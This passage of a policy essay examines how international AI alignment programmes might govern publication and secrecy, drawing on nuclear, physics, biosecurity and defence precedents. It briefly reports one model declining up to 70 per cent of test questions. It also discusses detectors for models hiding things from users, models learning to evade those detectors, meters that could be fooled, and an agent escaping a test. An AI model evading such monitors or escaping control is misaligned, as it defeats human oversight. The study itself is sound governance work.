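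They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In a Fortune article that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued mainly that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her argument. But both are American and have some of the most capable models in the world, so their success does not show how soon a less advanced laboratory could do the same.

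Pausing the research might delay the next discovery and would reduce the number of people who could leak existing ones. But it would not fix the systems already in use, and it would leave defenders knowing less if a foreign laboratory continued. Restricting who sees the findings is easier to justify than stopping the research.

### What existing partnerships share

Companies and governments cooperate on AI safety in several ways, but they have published much more about the purpose of this work than about who may veto a publication.

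| Arrangement | What partners provide | Rule on publication and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise | Tests of each other's released models | None public; both companies published results |
| International network of government AI institutes | Joint tests, methods and staff | A public mission statement, but apparently no detailed public rule |
| Alignment Project | Grants, computing power and advice for researchers | The launch announcement did not set one for risky findings |
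| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | A signed agreement that the Forum has described but apparently not published |

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results in August. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary programming interface, with some safeguards relaxed. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

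Neither company had to share its model's parameters or training methods. The exercise covered only released models, so a competitor could have run many of the tests as a paying customer. TechCrunch reported that shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the two events were unrelated.

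The international network began in November 2024 with government institutes or offices from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The second tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information.

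The members published reports on these exercises. They had little reason to keep the results secret, because anyone could obtain the models used in the first two and most of the work was about how to run comparable tests. The exercises provided useful experience, but they do not show how the network would respond if a member found a prompt that made a leading model give reliable help with a biological weapon. Members would then have to decide whether to tell the developer, each other or the public first.

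Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. It announced the project in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and it had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

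Of these four arrangements, the Alignment Project is the most likely to produce new alignment methods, some of which may also raise capabilities. Most academic grant holders will presumably want to publish these methods. The funders could require researchers to report an unexpected capability gain before publication, much as NIH required EcoHealth to report unexpected virus growth. The funders would have to define such a gain in terms researchers could measure.

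Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. For example, if a member discovers a way to make its model ignore its safeguards that probably works on other models too, it can warn the other members privately so that they can prepare a defence.

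Private sharing suits this kind of finding because the recipients can act on it and publication would help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell how much the members share, or whether they hold back flaws that would embarrass them. Sharing also needs clear limits, because competition law restricts what competitors may tell each other about products and plans. The Forum's members are all American companies, so the agreement does not show what a Chinese developer would accept.

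### China's draft controls and talks with the United States

Governments can prevent sharing that researchers want. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. China's commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

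Suppose a laboratory in Beijing develops a training method that makes a restricted model less deceptive, and a British institute wants to study it. If the laboratory has already published the method, the exemption applies. If it has not, and the method matches an entry on the list, the laboratory may need a licence to send the institute the details. It would also need one to install the model on a British server, but it could let the institute's researchers test the model through a programming interface, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models.

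China's exemption for public information, like the EU's, does not help researchers who want to share an unpublished method with only a few trusted colleagues abroad. This is reasonable if the government wants to control who gets an advantage, but it hampers private cooperation on the riskiest findings.

The list was still a draft in early December. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, exporters have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. How much this hinders research will depend on how broadly officials read the entries and how quickly they process applications.

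In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced AI models, except those whose parameters were public. That May, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

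Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Each government could therefore later describe the commitment differently.

Neither government appears to have published rules on what the dialogue's participants may exchange or keep confidential. An incident channel would need such rules early. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and broke into computers in the other, a useful warning would have to describe what the agent could do and which defences had failed. The receiving government would need those details to protect its systems, but could also use them to learn about the other side's models.

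## Comparing the cases and applying them to a shared alignment programme

A shared alignment programme, like the Chinese-American incident channel, would need rules on who may see a sensitive finding, who may pass it on, and what happens if a partner leaves. Older collaborations have handled these questions very differently.

| Case | Who decides | When | What they judge | Default | When a partner leaves or loses access |
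|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | National licensing authorities; the Council for joint rules | Before each controlled transfer, and at publication | Items and technical knowledge | Share and publish | It keeps its licences and still owes its share of construction costs |
| CERN | Member states choose the field; experiments approve papers | At the founding, then before publication | Mostly the field; items when shipping, partners for joint projects | Publish | It loses access and recognition but can read every paper |
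| H5N1 papers | Journals, after advice from a US board; Dutch officials for one paper | After the experiments | A result | Publish unless someone objects | There was no joint body to leave, but Indonesia had withheld viruses in 2007 |
| US pathogen grants | The funder | Before the grant, then through reports | The experiment and, since 2026, the partner's country | Fund with conditions; since 2026, nothing in countries of concern | Funding stops, but NIH never received Wuhan's notebooks |
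| British-American nuclear work | For weapon designs, the government that owns the information | Before each exchange | The partner, then the information | Restrict from the moment of creation | The US cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain built a bomb alone |
| Nuclear safety help to Moscow | The government offering help | Before contact | A device or a measurement | Withhold | Each side keeps what it has learned |
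| F-35 | American officials | Before most releases | The item and the recipient together | Withhold until approved | The US removed Turkey and withheld its aircraft |
| AUKUS | The US State Department, with the allies' governments | When approving users and revising the list | The partner, then the item | Share among approved users | No member has left |

### Patterns and counterexamples

Partners avoid many arguments by agreeing on the scope of the research before it starts, as CERN's founders did. But an early decision helps only if someone has to apply it. The American list of risky biology experiments did not stop the H5N1 projects, because nobody had to check them against it. Partners also can't plan for a danger that the researchers don't recognise, as when two Berkeley physicists published a clue to plutonium in 1940.

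Deciding late to withhold a result can also work. The journal withheld the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin when the paper was ready, and it had a clear reason to release the sequence later. A shared programme therefore needs a way to handle unexpected results as well as an early agreement on scope.

National law usually prevails over joint rules. ITER's members wrote this into their agreement, and the US Congress ended an exchange that Roosevelt had promised Churchill. In AUKUS, by contrast, the governments changed their laws to suit the partnership, although that took three years. National law also has limits abroad. NIH asked for the notebooks from Wuhan but did not receive them.

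Withholding knowledge from a partner can damage a collaboration. Britain repeated work that the Americans had already done, and Indonesia stopped sending viruses when it saw too little in return. But Britain stayed in the F-35 programme without the source code and adapts its aircraft through mission data instead. The damage seems to depend more on whether a partner can still do what it joined to do than on how much it is denied.

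The H5N1 experts found it impractical to share details with only some people. Yet British and American weapons scientists have shared secrets selectively since 1958, and the Los Alamos licences for tritium technology covered every ITER member. In both cases, officials had named the recipients and settled the legal questions before anyone had an urgent result to send. The influenza researchers were trying to make these arrangements during a public dispute, for laboratories in many countries.

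Departures can cause problems even when the rules provide for them. Under the ITER Agreement, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so the member would remain for at least another year. Altmann and colleagues, who oppose the sanctions, report that CERN lost know-how when it broke with Russia and that many of the excluded scientists say they would refuse to return.

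### Where alignment research differs

Alignment findings are easier to copy than most of the knowledge in these cases. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still had to build plants to make plutonium before it could test a bomb. A new training method may be a short program that a recipient can run the same day. A partner that leaves can keep its copy, and nobody else can tell whether it has deleted it. The others can withdraw only what they continue to supply, such as computing time, access to new models or later improvements.

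Alignment research also needs no rare material. Inspectors can count uranium and governments can refuse to export tritium, but a researcher can test many alignment methods on one ordinary AI chip. Applying those methods to the largest models, however, takes huge numbers of chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. A method that raises capability is therefore worth more to some partners than to others, even if they all receive it on the same day.

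CERN owns its accelerators, so its member states can decide who uses them. A shared alignment programme would probably have to study models that belong to companies. A company could refuse access, attach conditions, or withdraw its model if the research became embarrassing. Governments could build their own models instead, but then the programme would also be doing capability research.

Finally, these findings can matter within months. Abecassis and colleagues noted in 2025 that some open models nearly matched closed ones after about three months. An EU export licence can take several months, and the American policy on pathogens gives its review body 90 days. A committee working at that pace might approve a safety method after developers had released the models that needed it, or protect a secret that competitors had since discovered independently. But the field's speed also makes secrecy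 less of a burden, because a short delay may achieve most of what a permanent restriction would.

### A CERN for AI, open or closed

Many proposals for a joint AI laboratory borrow CERN's name, including an early one by Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), he argued that a collaboration on CERN's scale would share its results globally, bring together scientists from many disciplines, and fund ambitious basic research.

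The CERN name now covers AI projects with quite different aims. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a laboratory that would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy from a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control AI systems. It also gives an argument for concentrating the most advanced work in a single international project, which may be easier to protect than many separate ones if each additional developer brings large safety and security risks.

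*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes a safety-only version called the AI Safety Project. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and would get access to models through agreements with their developers. It would publish insights relevant to safety. Member states could jointly own other commercially valuable innovations, or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. This resembles ITER's division between public research and commercial use, but it depends on someone being able to tell a safety insight from a commercial one, and a result can be both, as RLHF was.

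Ho and colleagues themselves raise two objections. Safety researchers may work best alongside the people who build the models, and a separate institution could draw them away. Researchers with access to a model might also copy its parameters, imitate it by collecting its answers, or learn how to rebuild it. Their remedies include joint appointments, restricted membership and dividing information among teams. They also note that researchers can develop many tests through an ordinary programming interface, and that interpretability research needs a model's parameters but perhaps not those of the newest model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that leading companies might do less safety research of their own if a joint project did it for them.

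Chatham House, a British think tank, lists what a CERN-like body for AI safety would need, including platforms for open research communication and staff to manage relations with companies and governments. Those two needs may conflict, because a company is more likely to lend its model if it can read papers before they are published, and researchers are more likely to join if the company can't block publication.

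*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes security tiers to accommodate both open and secret work. Lower-tier programmes would mostly fund researchers across Europe. Sensitive programmes, in an upper tier, would almost always use in-house teams, with very little outside collaboration. Secrecy would be the exception, and hiding information without a clear security reason could end a programme.

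The laboratory would restrict access to its models in stages as they became more dangerous. It would first publish their parameters, then license them only to qualified companies, and finally keep the parameters and let customers use the models remotely. Its first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada, with different levels of membership if others joined later.

The weak point is that the laboratory's leaders would choose the tier after a three-month trial period, before most of the research was done. If a lower-tier team then discovered something dangerous, partners in several countries might have the result before anyone moved the programme to a secure building.

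In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a coalition of companies and countries that would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then pool safety research, and only after that combine its members' work on capabilities. He suggests trying out a system in which different people know different technical secrets, so that one leaker or defector could not reveal everything. The Quebec Agreement divided up knowledge in a similar way.

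But Brundage does not want the project itself to be secret, because he thinks too much secrecy would deprive it of outside criticism and make other countries suspect an attempt to race ahead. He also acknowledges that dividing up the secrets might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He discusses other objections too: the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy, concentrate too much power, or fail because the United States and China trust each other so little. A member with a secret project of its own might use its votes to slow down the joint one. He has suggestions for most of these problems but is unsure what to do about military uses, and he leaves the rules on commercial use open.

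Abecassis and colleagues instead want mid-sized powers to build leading models together so that they do not depend on the United States or China. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, other countries. Such a partnership would treat a capability gain as a success, so its members would have good reason to keep a safety method to themselves if it also improved their models. It would also leave out the two countries with about 90 per cent of the computing power, where most of the systems that need alignment methods are likely to be.

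Seven European countries launched a similar initiative, European Future AI (EFAI), in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French government statement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) presents it as a way to advance "sovereign" European research. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and use public computing time, and that private partners have pledged 800 million euros over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than 1 billion euros, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. Petropoulos and colleagues estimated that a CERN for AI would need 30 to 35 billion euros in its first three years. The Science|Business commentary *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's own AI initiatives fall far short of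 what is needed.

Others have proposed bodies to oversee AI developers. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Such bodies would not have to develop training methods, but they would need reliable tests, and so would have to decide who could see the tests.

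### What secrecy costs safety

Fewer people can find mistakes in an unpublished method. In 1958, for example, the Americans noticed a weakness in British warhead safety that had lasted through years when the two sides could not compare designs. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether anyone is managing a danger. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the US government shared the details of an AI framework only with the companies taking part. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know".

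An unpublished method also protects fewer systems. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and a new method halves that chance. With these invented figures, the chance of at least one serious failure that year falls from about 18 per cent to about 17 per cent if one developer uses the method, and to about 10 per cent if all ten do.

| Who uses the method | Chance of at least one serious failure |
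|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% |
| Three members of a closed programme | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.98⁷ ≈ 16% |
| All ten developers | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% |

Keeping the method within the programme gives up most of the benefit. But if the method also raises capability, the seven outsiders might adopt only the part that does so. If that increased their risk to 3 per cent each, publication would raise the total to about 22 per cent, which is higher than if nobody had discovered the method. The case for publishing therefore depends on whether developers can easily separate the part that raises capability from the part that improves safety. If they can't, anyone who copies the method for commercial reasons also gets the protection.

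### Rules for a hypothetical programme

Suppose public institutes in six countries start a shared alignment programme. The other five regard one of the countries as a rival, and three companies let the programme study their models. The partners could borrow these rules from the older cases:

- Publication is the default, as at CERN. A review panel from the six countries can delay a paper for up to 90 days, and for longer only if five countries agree.
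- A researcher who sees an unexpected capability gain above a set threshold must stop and tell the panel within 24 hours, much as American rules now require for dangerous pathogen research.
- Companies declare what they already own when they join, and license it for the programme's research, as ITER's suppliers do.
- The governments issue licences for exchanges among all the members before work begins, as the United States did for ITER's tritium technology.
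- Anyone who receives restricted details needs the originator's permission to pass them on, as in the British-American nuclear exchange.

### A training method that also makes models more useful

An institute develops a training method that halves how often models deceive their users. The models also seem better at programming. To check whether the method caused this, the team trains the same model with and without it, then gives both versions the same kind of programming test.

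The test needs enough questions to detect the gain. If each version answers about 60 per cent of 250 questions correctly, the margin of error for the difference between them is almost 9 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence and treating the two scores as independent. With 2,500 questions it is less than 3 points. A programme that set its threshold at 5 points but used the shorter test would often miss gains it meant to catch.

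If the gain is below the threshold, the team publishes at once. If it is above, the team tells the panel within a day, and all the institutes and companies receive the method at the same time. ITER's rule of equal treatment is useful because a company that got the method first could release a better product before the others had read the paper. The panel then has 90 days to find out whether developers could use the method for its capability gain alone. If they could not, publishing would do the most for safety.

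The threshold could fail even if everyone is honest. Five methods might each improve programming by 4 points and together improve it by 20, without anyone having to report a gain. The panel should also test the methods together. A team that wants to publish quickly might choose tests that do not show the gain, so someone else should choose them.

The companies could use the method in their products during the delay and would benefit from every extra month, so they have no vote on the panel. But the governments may want to protect their own companies, and five of them could keep extending the delay over the sixth's objection. The sixth would then be bound by a rule that now mainly served its competitors. A final deadline, perhaps of a year, would limit the harm.

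National law could also stop the exchange. The host government might revoke the team's licence because it considers the gain too valuable to send to the rival, and the programme could not overrule that decision. The rival would probably then withhold its own next discovery, and the partners would end up sharing only results that none of them wanted to keep to themselves.

### An interpretability finding

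Researchers studying a company's unreleased model find an internal pattern that appears when the model is hiding something from a user. They can see the pattern only because the company lets them work on its premises. Brundage suggests on-site access like this, or a specially designed interface, for studying the most capable models without releasing them.

At first, only the team and the company know about the pattern. The details of the model belong to the company as background knowledge, while the method for finding the pattern is generated knowledge and belongs to the programme. The team repeats the work on an older model whose parameters are public, and publishes the method and those results within a few weeks. Other developers can then look for the same pattern in their own models.

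The company might claim that the method was its own idea, especially if one of its employees was in the room. The declaration the company made when it joined would help settle the dispute only if it was specific. A company that declared "all techniques for analysing language models" would have claimed almost everything the programme might discover.

The problem is harder if the pattern does not appear in the older model. The team would then have to publish a claim that outsiders could not test, or persuade the company to let another institute check it. The second option is better, and the partners should write it into the access agreement at the start, because the company has little reason to admit another institute after an embarrassing finding.

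Publishing the method could even make it less reliable. If a developer trains its model to stop producing the pattern, the model may learn to hide things in another way. The programme could ask a few institutes to keep some detectors unpublished and use them only for testing. Those detectors would get less outside scrutiny, but developers could not train their models against them directly.

### A test for dangerous abilities

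A virologist and an AI researcher want to build a test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. Here the partners already know that the result will be sensitive, so they should agree on who will receive it before the work starts.

The programme would publish the test's purpose, how it was validated, and each model's overall score. Only named testers at a few institutes would see the questions, the answers and the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Developers would submit their models for testing. Bucknall and colleagues report early evidence that secure testing environments can keep test data private. A country could therefore use the test without owning it, much as Britain can prepare data for its F-35s without seeing the source code.

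If the rival's testers see the questions, its government gains a way to measure progress towards a dangerous ability. If they don't, the government may refuse to submit its models or dismiss a bad score as invented. As a compromise, each side could write part of the test and run it on the other's models in a secure environment that both have inspected. The two sides would still have to trust each other's experts, and neither could fully check the other's questions.

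The test can fail even if nobody steals it. If questions leak into a model's training data, the model may do well because it was trained on the answers, and testers will overestimate its ability. A poor test can also miss a dangerous model. Outsiders are less likely to notice either problem because they cannot examine the questions. The programme should therefore pay independent specialists to review the test and should replace some questions regularly.

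The partners also need to decide what to do with a bad result. If a model reliably helps with a virus, the testers should tell its developer and all six governments the same day. That notice should leave out the prompt that produced the answer, though the developer will need the prompt to fix the model. The public should learn of the finding once the developer has fixed the model, or after a set period if it has not.

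### A method of verifying an agreement

Suppose the six countries agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations unless they notify each other. The stability of this agreement would depend on their ability to verify that every country complies. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes a similar point about a much stricter agreement.

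An institute proposes meters that record how hard the chips in a data centre are working. Inspectors could then estimate the size of a training run:

Calculations = number of chips × maximum speed × share of that speed used × time

A cluster of 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the limit. An error of 5 per cent in any of these four figures could put the true total below the limit, so the agreement would have to specify how close to the limit a country may go.

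All members and the public should see the meter's design from the beginning. Each government needs to be sure that nobody has hidden a way to fake the readings, and it is unlikely to rely on a meter that only its rival understands. The data from each site can remain confidential. As in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the partners would agree in advance which signals the instruments may record and which they must block. For instance, a meter might report the total number of calculations but nothing about the model or its training data.

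A newly discovered flaw is the exception to openness. If a researcher finds a way to make the meter read too low, publishing it at once would tell every government how to cheat. Telling only her own government would be worse, because that government could cheat while the others still trusted the readings. She should tell all six governments at the same time and publish after a fixed period, whether or not they have repaired the meter. National law could defeat this rule too, if her government classified the flaw before she told the others. Two institutes in different countries should therefore examine every meter, so that no government can count on being the only one to know.

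Even a perfect meter would not cover sites that a country hadn't declared. Inspectors could also miss a training run split among several data centres unless they added up the readings. The limit would become less meaningful as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Some of those improvements might come from the programme's own alignment research, so the partners would have to review the limit whenever they published a method that made training more efficient.
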